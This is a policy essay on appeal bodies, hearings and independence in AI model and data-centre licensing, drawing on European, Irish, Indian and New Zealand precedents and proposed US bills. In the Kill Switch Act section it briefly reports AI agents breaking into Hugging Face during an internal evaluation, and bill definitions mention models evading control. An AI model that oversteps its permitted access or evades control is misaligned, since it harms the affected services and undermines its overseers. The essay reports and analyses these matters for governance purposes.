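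Article 9 of the Aarhus Convention, a mainly European environmental treaty, is the most useful of these provisions for neighbours and campaigners. The British government's FCDO published the text as *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005). People must be able to challenge the "substantive and procedural legality" of certain permits before a court or another independent and impartial body if they have a sufficient interest or, where national law requires it, can show that the decision impairs a right. Environmental groups that meet national requirements qualify automatically. The procedure must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive".

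The treaty's list of covered projects includes combustion plants with a heat input of at least 50 megawatts (MW). A gas plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity reaches that threshold at an output of 20 MW, and many data centres use far more than that. Other projects qualify if they may significantly affect the environment. A government can exempt a project that serves national defence, such as a military computing centre, if it thinks public participation would harm that purpose.

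England relies on judicial review to comply with Article 9. A claimant who loses normally has to pay no more than £5,000 of the other side's costs, or £10,000 if the claimant is an organisation. The convention's compliance committee expressed concern in 2010 about how little English judges examine the substance of decisions, but did not find a breach.

None of these provisions requires a government to create an appeal body for AI. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights can require more when a case depends on disputed facts, but a state could also meet that requirement by giving an existing court wider powers.

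### The Netherlands after Benthem

In *Benthem*, the Dutch government had been the final judge of a gas licence. After the case, a temporary law let the Council of State's disputes section decide such appeals itself from 1988, instead of advising ministers. A general law on administrative disputes made the change permanent in 1994.

The Council of State still advised the government on new laws, so its independence could be questioned. In *Kleyn v Netherlands* (2003), people living near a planned railway argued that the Council could not fairly judge their case after advising on the legislation involved. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint by twelve votes to five, because the earlier advice and the later case did not concern the same decision. A government could apply this to AI by letting an appeal body comment on draft licensing rules but not on any company's application.

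The reform had a drawback for people who disagreed with the government's policy. Under the old system, ministers could reconsider a permit in full and replace it with a better one, while the judges who now hear appeals mainly check whether a decision is lawful. But the judges can get technical reports from STAB, an independent foundation of environmental and planning experts, whereas the technical report in Benthem's case came from an official in the responsible ministry.

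The judges of the Dutch Council of State were independent but still deferred too much to officials. For years they accepted a harsh reading of childcare benefit law, under which parents who made small mistakes had to repay large sums. They abandoned that reading in 2019 and acknowledged in 2021 that they should have done so sooner.

### Ireland's planning board

Irish ministers decided planning appeals until the 1970s, and critics suspected them of favouring political friends. A 1976 Act transferred the appeals to a new board, An Bord Pleanála, which started work in 1977. The board considered each application afresh, and both developers and neighbours who had lodged objections with the council could appeal. The board had to consider government policy, but a later Act barred the minister from exercising any power over a particular case.

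Ministers still chose the board's members, and complaints about political appointments followed. A 1983 Act ended the sitting members' terms. From then on, ministers had to choose the chair from a committee's shortlist and most other members from names that outside organisations put forward.

The board later had a scandal that did not involve ministers. Its deputy chair resigned in 2022 during inquiries into possible conflicts of interest, and afterwards pleaded guilty to failing to declare property interests properly. A shortage of members then contributed to a large backlog. In June 2025 a new body, An Coimisiún Pleanála, replaced the board under legislation that also introduced statutory deadlines.

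The best-known complaint about delay concerns Apple's plan for an €850 million data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland. The council approved it in September 2015, and the board upheld that decision 11 months later, after a public hearing. Objectors then went to court, and Apple abandoned the project in May 2018, blaming delays in the approval process. By then the court challenge had taken longer than the merits appeal, so abolishing the board would not have removed most of the delay.

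Ireland's appeal body has also refused a major project, the data centre at Killala. It applied the national climate plan in that case, which suggests that independent experts can apply a government's policy without a minister making the final decision.

### India's telecoms tribunal

In the 1990s India's Department of Telecommunications made policy, licensed private phone companies and ran phone services that competed with them. Parliament created a regulator in 1997, but the Delhi High Court ruled the next year that the regulator had no authority over the department's licensing decisions. In 2000 Parliament responded by setting up the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal. The tribunal settles disputes between the government and its licensees and between companies, and hears appeals against the regulator's decisions. Its chair must be a current or former Supreme Court judge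 or chief justice of a High Court, and its other members can be telecoms specialists.

When mobile companies objected to the government letting fixed-line companies sell a limited mobile service, the tribunal at first treated this as a policy question that it should leave largely alone. In 2002 India's Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that Parliament had made the tribunal an expert body with wider powers than a court has on judicial review, and that the tribunal should use them. The tribunal reexamined the dispute, and a majority still upheld the service.

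The tribunal has since ruled against the department in important cases. In 2014 it cancelled a ban on mobile companies sharing their 3G networks, along with penalties of about 12 billion rupees. In 2015 it rejected the department's broad method of calculating licence fees. The Supreme Court reversed the fee ruling in 2019, about 16 years after the dispute began, leaving companies owing more than a trillion rupees.

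India's tribunal is the closest of the four precedents to AI licensing, because the department was policymaker, licensor and competitor at once. The rulings suggest that a tribunal can rule against a licensor even when the government appoints the tribunal's members. But the fee dispute is a reason not to allow several levels of appeal, which left companies unsure for years how much they owed.

### New Zealand's expert panels

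In 2024 New Zealand's government introduced a bill to speed up approval of large projects such as mines, roads and housing estates. An expert panel would have reported to three ministers, who would have made the final decision. Simpson Grierson's *Select committee reports back on the Fast-track Approvals Bill* called this a major change from usual practice. Inside Government reported that the Auditor-General had pointed out that ministers would not have to give reasons for departing from a panel's advice.

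Parliament's Environment Committee received 26,855 submissions on the bill, many of them warning of bias, corruption or lobbying. In August 2024 the government backed down and announced in *Changes to the Fast-track Approvals Bill* (2024) that the panels would make the final decisions. The committee agreed, expecting the change to increase confidence that decisions would be "independent, objective, and well informed", according to RNZ's *New fast-track bill criteria still 'heavily weighted against environment'* (2024). The panels replaced ministers as the first decision-makers, so they are not appeal bodies. A minister still chooses which projects enter the process, apart from 149 listed in the Act.

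The panels have worked fairly quickly, taking an average of 119 working days (about 24 weeks) from when officials accepted an application as complete, according to the New Zealand Government's *First solar farm fast-tracked* (2026). But the process has been expensive. The agency that runs it expected each application to cost public bodies and panels about NZ$250,000, and now estimates that some cost more than NZ$500,000. Applicants are supposed to pay, but some councils have absorbed part of the cost, as RNZ's *Environmental Protection Authority admits cost of running government’s fast-track process in excess* (2026) describes.

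By August 2026, panels had approved 30 projects. That total is weak evidence about their independence, because a minister had selected many of the projects and the Act favours development. Partial refusals are better evidence. One panel approved 518 homes and two solar farms at Ashbourne, in Waikato, but rejected a retirement village and some of the proposed housing because they would have used highly productive farmland (New Zealand Government, *Seventh Fast-track housing development approved*, 2026).

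The Delmore housing scheme, near Auckland, shows how a government can influence panels without contacting them. In 2025 a panel's draft decision found that the scheme's costs outweighed its benefits, and the developer withdrew. A ministry briefing that September discussed options for responding to the draft, and in December Parliament amended the Act. The developer applied again in January 2026 and won approval. According to the New Zealand Government's *Delmore residential development Fast-tracked* (2026), the second panel noted that the amended Act allowed conditions recognising infrastructure adequate to support a project. The developer had proposed to supply water and treat wastewater privately, so the scheme may also have succeeded on its merits.

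The government's amendment bill also proposed to let ministers issue policy statements on the benefits of particular types of project, and panels would have to consider these statements. In *Submission on the Fast-track Approvals Amendment Bill*, New Zealand's independent environment commissioner, Upton (2025), praised the existing panels' quality but warned that the statements could make approval almost inevitable. The minister in charge, Chris Bishop, replied in RNZ's *Fast Track law* (2025) that panels would still weigh those benefits against environmental harm and make the final decision.

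Bishop was right that ministers would not be deciding individual cases, and elected politicians should be able to set national priorities. But a statement about the benefits of something as specific as gold mining in one small region could settle the main issue in a pending application. A government that creates an AI appeal body should therefore have to publish its policies before a company applies, and should not be able to use a new policy in an appeal that has already begun.

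### Five questions for deciding

No treaty or court uses the following questions as a single test, but together they cover the main concerns in the case law.

- Is the dispute about fact or policy? An appeal body that settled a policy dispute would have to make policy.
- How strong is the government's interest in the outcome? A general wish for growth is weaker than a share in a competitor's profits.
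- Can a court reach the facts? A court that can hear witnesses and make its own findings may make a new body unnecessary.
- How grave is the possible harm, and can anyone reverse it? This applies to the public as well as to the company.
- Does the dispute require specialist knowledge? If so, a tribunal with expert members may do better than a general court.

A separate merits appeal is worthwhile if the decisive dispute is about facts that no independent person has properly examined, and either the government has a strong interest in the outcome or a mistake would do serious, lasting harm. The need for specialist knowledge mostly affects which type of body should hear the appeal. If judges could decide the facts after hearing expert witnesses, Parliament could widen the powers of an existing court instead of creating a new body.

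A pure policy dispute should not go to a separate appeal body, even when the government has a strong interest in the outcome. For example, an unelected tribunal should not decide whether a country trades with a rival power just because the responsible department owns some shares. The government should sell the shares or give the decision to a minister in another department.

The table applies the questions to three invented disputes.

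| Question | Data centre refused on national policy | Model licence revoked over a disputed test | Chip licence refused by a department with a financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or policy? | Policy | Mostly fact | Both |
| Government's interest | Weak, and would normally favour approval | Moderate, because its own institute ran the test | Strong, because it owns part of a competitor |
| Can a court reach the facts? | No need, because an inspector has already heard the evidence | Not adequately on judicial review | Hardly, because Congress has excluded most challenges |
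| Harm | Delay and expense, but the company can apply elsewhere | Heavy losses for the company, or a possible attack | A lost sale, or chips in a foreign army's hands |
| Specialist knowledge | Planning | Biology, statistics and model testing | Intelligence and trade |
| Best remedy | Judicial review | Merits appeal to an expert tribunal | Independent panel for the facts, and another department for the policy |

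#### The data centre

Suppose government policy allows large data centres only where the electricity grid has spare capacity. After a public inquiry, the planning minister refuses Larkfield's 300 MW project because the local grid is full. Larkfield agrees that the grid is full but thinks the policy is foolish. A tribunal could help Larkfield only by rewriting the policy, so judicial review is enough, as it was in *Alconbury*.

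A separate appeal body could be needed if a council approved Larkfield's project without an inquiry and neighbours disputed its noise figures. Nobody independent would have tested the evidence, and a finished data centre is very hard to remove. Neighbours in Ireland could take that dispute to a merits appeal, but neighbours in England could not.

#### The model licence

Suppose the AI developer Hollin received its licence, but the minister revoked it a year later, after the government's testing institute repeated its biological weapons test and got the same result. Nine of the 20 volunteers who used the model succeeded, compared with five of the 20 who didn't. Hollin says the markers made mistakes and the sample was too small.

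An expert tribunal could have the answers independently re-marked or order a larger experiment. If 200 volunteers succeeded at the same rates, 45 of the 100 with the model would complete the tasks, compared with 25 of the 100 without it. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 0.25% of the time, down from 16% in the smaller test. A judge who thought the original evidence too weak could normally only send the case back to the minister.

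The tribunal should apply the minister's published policy on how much danger the public must accept, not set its own. If that policy is to refuse any model that gives novices serious help, the tribunal should decide whether Hollin's model does so.

#### The chip licence

Suppose the Commerce Department refuses to let one of Intel's competitors sell processors to a company abroad, fearing that the buyer will pass them to a foreign army. Commerce also owns about a tenth of Intel. The competitor says Commerce has mistaken the buyer for another company with a similar name.

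An independent panel with security clearance could find out who the buyer is and compare the refusal with Commerce's decisions on Intel's applications for similar buyers. That comparison would be the best available check on favouritism. If the facts supported Commerce, a department with no shares in Intel should decide whether the sale was too risky for foreign policy. Selling the Intel stake would solve the problem more completely, because the president oversees both departments.

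### Who sits on the body and who can appeal

Irish experience suggests that ministers should not have a free choice of an appeal body's members. An independent committee could propose candidates for terms of perhaps six years, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity. Terms should not be renewable, so that members are not tempted to please whoever controls reappointment. An AI tribunal could have a judge as chair and a panel of part-time specialists, who would have to declare their investments and stay out of cases involving recent employers or their competitors. Because there are few such specialists, the tribunal might need some from abroad.

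The US Constitution limits this design. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges could not make final decisions for the executive branch unless a Senate-confirmed official could review those decisions. Congress could avoid that problem by having the Senate confirm the members of an AI appeal board, but confirmation might make appointments slower and more partisan.

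An appeal body that hears appeals only from companies will correct mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals. Victoria, Australia, has this problem with its fast-track planning scheme, in which the planning minister decides applications. Head Topics' *Victoria Planning Minister Rejects Quarry Amid Fast-Track Scrutiny* reports that a campaign group counted one refusal and about 264 approvals. The company that was refused can appeal to a tribunal, but councils and residents cannot appeal against the approvals. A government spokesperson said developers often improve their proposals before applying, so the figures do not prove bias.

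A government could copy Ireland by allowing anyone who took part in the original decision on a data centre to appeal against it. This rule would not work for AI models, which may affect almost everyone. A statute could instead let a few approved safety and consumer groups appeal against a model's licence if they first show the tribunal that they have a serious argument about the evidence. Competitors should be able to appeal too, because they are likely to notice favouritism first. In *Tele2* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that companies could appeal against telecoms decisions that affected their rights, even if the decisions were addressed to a competitor.

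### Changing the decision and suspending it

An appeal body needs the power to replace a decision, or the case will go back to the decision-maker whose interest caused the complaint, as Marks & Spencer's did. Ministers who worry about losing control may ask for a power to overrule the appeal body in exceptional cases. In Europe, that power could defeat the purpose of creating the body, because under *Van de Hurk* a body that ministers can overrule does not satisfy Article 6.

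The main objection to a separate appeal body is that unelected experts would overrule an accountable minister. But ministers would remain accountable for policy, because they could change it for future applicants and explain the change to Parliament. They would lose control only over how the policy applied to the facts of one case.

The law must also specify what happens while the appeal is pending. Under Article 31 of the EU telecoms code, a decision stays in force unless someone orders otherwise. Permits from the US Environmental Protection Agency generally take effect only after any internal appeal. Both rules can make sense for AI. A suspended model should normally stay off at first, since the company can switch it back on later. A disputed data centre should normally remain unbuilt.

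A tribunal could then weigh the possible losses. Let *p* be the probability that the developer is right, *L* its weekly loss while its model is off, and *D* the weekly harm to the public if the model is on and the minister is right. Lifting the suspension does more good than harm if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. If *L* is £2 million and *D* is £50 million, the tribunal should lift the suspension only if it is more than 96% sure that the developer is right. If *D* is £500,000, it need only be more than 20% sure. Nobody could estimate *D* precisely for a biological weapon, but the calculation shows why even a small chance of disaster can justify keeping a model off when minor misuse usually would not.

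### Secret evidence

Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission can examine secret evidence and overturn a minister's decision to deport someone on national security grounds. Before it existed, three advisers reviewed these deportations in private. They could only make recommendations, and the person facing deportation had no lawyer at the review. Britain defended this system with an argument governments often make, that an outside body cannot safely handle national security cases. The European Court of Human Rights found the system inadequate in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), and Parliament responded by creating the Commission.

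A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret material and argues before the commission for the person who cannot see it. After seeing it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person. This makes it hard to answer a specific allegation, such as a claim that a company's engineer met a foreign agent. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about detention, the European Court of Human Rights held that people must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. A company that loses a licence might be entitled to less detail than someone in detention.

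An AI tribunal would need special advocates with technical advisers, because a lawyer alone might miss a flaw in a classified test. For commercial secrets, the tribunal could follow *Mobistar* (2006), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a telecoms appeal body must have all the information it needs, including confidential material, and must protect that material. The tribunal could then see a rival's test results without showing them to the company that appeals.

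National security is a better reason for closed hearings than for having no appeal. In an emergency, it can also justify acting before a hearing. Some judgements, such as whether an export would upset an ally, should stay with ministers even after a closed hearing.

### Deadlines

An AI tribunal would need to work faster than most courts. Anthropic's two challenges to the Pentagon each took roughly ten times as long as the Fable 5 shutdown. A tribunal could decide within five working days whether to lift a suspension, and aim to finish the full appeal within 60. Data centre appeals could take longer because the buildings will last for decades.

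A strict deadline can favour one side if that side controls extensions. New Zealand's amendment bill proposed to limit panels to 60 working days after they receive comments, unless the applicant agreed to more. Upton objected that applicants often ask for too little time. In one complex case the applicant suggested 46 working days, and the official who appoints the panels allowed 100. The tribunal should grant extensions and publish its reasons, so that neither the company nor the ministry can win by stalling until the deadline.

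Limits on later court challenges also matter, because the court stage was the longest part of the Irish and Indian disputes. A US permitting bill that Congress sent to the president in December 2026 includes 150-day limits on judicial review, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). For AI, a government could allow one further appeal, directly to a senior court and only on points of law. A short time limit for going to court is easier to defend when an independent body has already examined the facts.

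## What would the current US proposals change?

The main bills in Congress would leave decisions about dangerous AI models with government departments, whose heads the president can dismiss. The most detailed bill would give a developer much more evidence and time to respond than Anthropic had in June 2026. Congress is less able than other legislatures to create an independent regulator because of a Supreme Court ruling that month.

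### Trump v. Slaughter

In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and judicial.

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "subordinates who exercise the President’s power are subject to removal by him", as quoted by Texas Standard. He reasoned that they answer to the president, and the president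 to the people, only if the president can remove them.

The law firm Jones Day (2026) concludes that Congress can no longer protect principal officers, who have no superior except the president, from dismissal at any executive agency. These officers include the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so their fixed terms no longer give them secure tenure.

Roberts's argument resembles Lord Hoffmann's in *Alconbury*. But *Alconbury* only allowed a minister to decide, and Parliament could still give the job to somebody independent. *Slaughter* prevents Congress from making the heads of executive agencies independent. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter herself had argued that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts".

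The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it let Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, keep her post while her lawsuit continues. The majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). It relied on the country's "long tradition of independent central banking" (quoted in Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). The Court also objected that Trump had not let Cook answer the charges against her before he dismissed her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

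An AI licensing body would struggle to qualify for the same exception. The United States has no tradition of independent AI regulation, and deciding whether a company may sell a product is ordinary executive work.

### What Congress can still protect

*Slaughter* does not directly address lower-ranking officers or civil servants, although Jones Day expects litigants to argue that the president can remove them too. Hearing officers usually belong to one of these groups. So for now, Congress could try to protect the person who hears a developer's evidence, even though it cannot protect the head of the agency from removal.

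However, a hearing officer protected from dismissal could not make final decisions. Under *Arthrex*, the 2021 ruling on patent judges, a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review decisions made for the executive branch. If Congress made the members of an AI appeal board principal officers so that their decisions were final, the president could dismiss them under *Slaughter*. If it made them lower-ranking officers with secure tenure, a politically appointed superior would have to be able to overrule them.

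Congress could avoid this problem by using the ordinary federal courts, whose judges have life tenure. Roberts listed those courts with the Federal Reserve as offices without executive power. Congress already tells judges to decide afresh whether an agency may withhold records under the Freedom of Information Act. It could similarly let a judge hear witnesses and make new findings about a disputed AI test, while leaving the department to decide how much risk is acceptable. Judges would need expert help, but they would have the independence that Congress can no longer give an agency head.

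### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict an AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's public release, further development or internal use by the company.

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A risk counts only if the model is likely enough to contribute materially to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

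The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding on the current facts.

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time for it, but would have to explain why in writing. The developer could then apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the application to decide.

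At the hearing, the Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic had neither protection in June. However, "adequate evidence" may be an easy standard to meet. The bill does not define it, and federal purchasing rules that use the same phrase for suspending contractors require only enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard may be appropriate for a few weeks in an emergency, but it is harder to justify for a shutdown that the Secretary keeps renewing, particularly since the bill offers no new hearing at renewal.

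The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any attempt to do so under another power.

That protection depends on the government's stated reason. In June, Commerce cited rules on military-intelligence use, and it could do so again. The developer would then have to prove that officials were really acting, at least in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophe. Judge Lin was willing to question whether the Pentagon's stated reasons were its real ones, but she had hostile posts, a hurried memo and friendly emails as evidence.

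The bill does little about the interests of the Secretary, who makes the decisions. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice, and would appoint this Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The Secretary also runs the AI export programme and heads the department, which owns shares in Intel. The emergency provisions do not stop officials who work on the export programme or the Intel stake from also preparing an order.

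### One emergency order, day by day

The July bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to assess their safety measures. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

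Marrick's verifier reports that the company's newest model can break into the control systems of power stations. Marrick replies that the verifier tested a version without the latest safeguards. The Secretary decides that the danger is too urgent for advance notice, and the timetable begins:

- On 1 March 2027 the Secretary serves a provisional order, and Marrick must switch the model off.
- Marrick has until 11 March to request a hearing, and does so that day.
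- The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April.
- The provisional order expires on 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- A final order issued on 15 April expires on 14 July unless the Secretary renews it.

The person presiding at the hearing would not be independent of the Secretary. The Secretary could preside or designate a hearing officer, and would make the final determination in either case. The bill does not require the officer to come from outside the team that prepared the order, stop that team from discussing the case with the officer privately, or give the officer security of tenure. A career civil servant would have some protection under other laws, but the Secretary would still have chosen them to preside.

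This would probably satisfy the US Constitution. *Withrow* lets one agency both investigate and decide a case, and *Mathews* can allow the hearing to come after the government has acted. The Administrative Procedure Act's stricter rules for formal hearings would probably not help Marrick, because the bill does not call for a decision "on the record".

The deadlines put useful pressure on the Secretary. If Marrick has requested a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the case. If the Secretary delays past 15 April, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue a similar one unless the facts are materially different.

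They are much less useful in a short dispute. Even if Marrick applied on 2 March, the Secretary could wait until 1 April to decide, whereas the Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days. Marrick's fastest option would be to ask the Secretary to rescind the order. The Secretary would have to answer within 14 days, but this leaves the decision with the same person.

Marrick could not get ordinary court review of the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire instead, a court might never consider whether the 45-day shutdown was lawful. The bill makes an exception for claims that the procedure, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether the exception covers a claim that this order was punishment for Marrick's political views. Under *Webster v. Doe*, a court would probably require clearer statutory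 language before refusing to hear such a claim.

After a final order, Marrick could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have 10 days to set a schedule but no deadline for its ruling, and the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the judge would not normally hold a new hearing on which version of the model the verifier had tested.

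Congress could fix much of this without creating another agency. It could require a career hearing officer, chosen by rotation, and ban that officer from discussing the case privately with the officials who prepared the order. The officer would publish findings of fact, as far as security allowed, and the Secretary could reject them only after giving Marrick reasons and a chance to reply. English ministers follow a similar rule after a planning inquiry. The Secretary would still make the final decision, so this should be compatible with *Arthrex*.

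### The revised FRONTIER bill, MONITOR and SAFE

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as safety audits and incident reports. The new version would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

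Two stronger proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House, including one Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison does not cover hearings, the burden of proof or court review, so it does not show whether the July timetable applies to any of the three.

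| Proposal | Power over a model | Who tests it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER, revised | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | Commerce |
| MONITOR | Approval needed before release | Private verifiers | Commerce |
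| SAFE, draft | Binding standards, power to block a release, and emergency orders | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce |

MONITOR would change what happens to a model when the government delays. Under the July FRONTIER bill, a model stays available unless the Secretary acts, and the Secretary must defend an order at the hearing. Under a licensing system, the model stays off the market until the government acts, so an official could hold it back by doing nothing. Requiring approval first may be the right default for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because an attack cannot be undone, whereas a delayed model can still be released.

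The due process clause and the Administrative Procedure Act would give a developer applying for the first time little protection, so MONITOR would need to set its own deadlines and require reasons for a refusal. If a deadline passes without a decision, an untested model should not be approved automatically, but the applicant could be entitled to ask a court to order a decision.

The SAFE AI Act would make the government less dependent on evidence from developers by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. Such dependence was one of the main weaknesses in the oversight of the 737 MAX. However, evaluators who spend years working beside a company's staff may come to share their outlook.

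SAFE would also let Commerce's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Politicians should answer for how fast capabilities are allowed to grow, because that is a policy question. If a company disputes a finding that it broke its limit, the dispute is about facts, and the company should be able to challenge the government's measurements before someone who did not make them. The centre would also need a new mandate, because it currently promotes American AI abroad.

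SAFE would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. During that time, the Secretary could halt a model before the binding safety standards existed, and the developer might struggle to show that its model was safe enough. Written reasons and a quick hearing would therefore be more important in the first 18 months than afterwards.

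The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a bill without the president's support would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry, so he may be unwilling to sign a strong bill. He might object less to one that leaves the decisions with his Secretary of Commerce.

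### Moving the power out of Commerce

The simplest way to separate promotion from licensing is to give them to different departments. In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off its AI system after a serious incident. Homeland Security would first consult Commerce and intelligence officials but would make the decision itself.

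The Kill Switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing, which leaves a large gap in its coverage. Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, using a model the company had not released.

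Homeland Security has no programme for selling American AI abroad and owns no stake in Intel, so it has less reason than Commerce to favour a particular company. The arrangement would resemble the British one for data centres and have the same weakness, since the secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce answer to the same president.

Congress could go further and create a separate agency to review the security of AI models. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss its head at will, but the agency could still have a single mission, its own technical staff and a legal duty to publish its reasons. A Secretary of Commerce can settle a conflict between exports and safety inside one office. With a separate agency, the president would have to overrule or dismiss its head to put exports first, and people would notice. But pressure can work without a dismissal, as the NRC's recent experience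 suggests. A small agency would also compete with Commerce for the same few experts.

### An industry self-regulator

Another proposal, backed by the Treasury, relies on a private body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and disciplines them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

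FINRA's staff are not government officials, so the president cannot dismiss them directly. A private body can also pay specialists more than the civil service does and revise its technical rules faster than Congress can amend a statute.

The government would still have a role in a private regulator's most serious decisions. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. An AI self-regulator would probably also need government review before it could shut down a developer. Under *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the head of the agency that did the review.

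The small number of leading AI companies would also make impartial panellists harder to find. FINRA's hearing panels usually include people from the industry, but FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can often find panellists with no stake in the case. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an engineer from one of them would be judging a direct competitor, much as the Alabama optometrists did in *Gibson*. An AI self-regulator should therefore exclude current employees and shareholders of AI developers from its panels, even if it asks them for technical evidence.

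The law professor Stavros Gadinis has proposed a privately governed standards board. If the board only wrote standards and a public body applied them, companies could still contest a licence decision before an official or a court. But the board's standards could decide many cases in advance. A board controlled by two or three large developers could require safety measures that only large developers could afford, giving them the kind of advantage RTT had over rival telephone sellers.

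### The charge of industry capture

Opponents of self-regulation argue that AI companies would control any body they paid for and staffed. Existing voluntary arrangements give some support to this concern. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House's Super Intelligence Force later gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, but auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients can replace them.

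Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argues that technology executives cannot reliably police themselves. Companies also try to influence legislation. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety, so this is a reason not to rely on a company's stated values.

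The best reply is that government departments can be captured too. Anthropic was trying to shape an Act of Congress rather than a private board's rules. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned during a security scandal. Nvidia depends on the Commerce Department for its chip export licences. A body with some distance from the White House might treat Nvidia's competitors more fairly than Commerce would.

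That reply supports outside technical work better than it supports letting an industry body decide cases. The July FRONTIER Act separates these roles, so that private verifiers would do the assessment and the Secretary would have the power to issue an emergency order. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and report their funding sources. They could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

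Each developer would still choose its own verifier, so a verifier known for being strict might lose business to a more lenient one. Congress could instead have the government assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on all large developers. Officials who do not promote AI exports should then make the assignments, because the Commerce Department could otherwise send the companies it favours to the most lenient verifiers.
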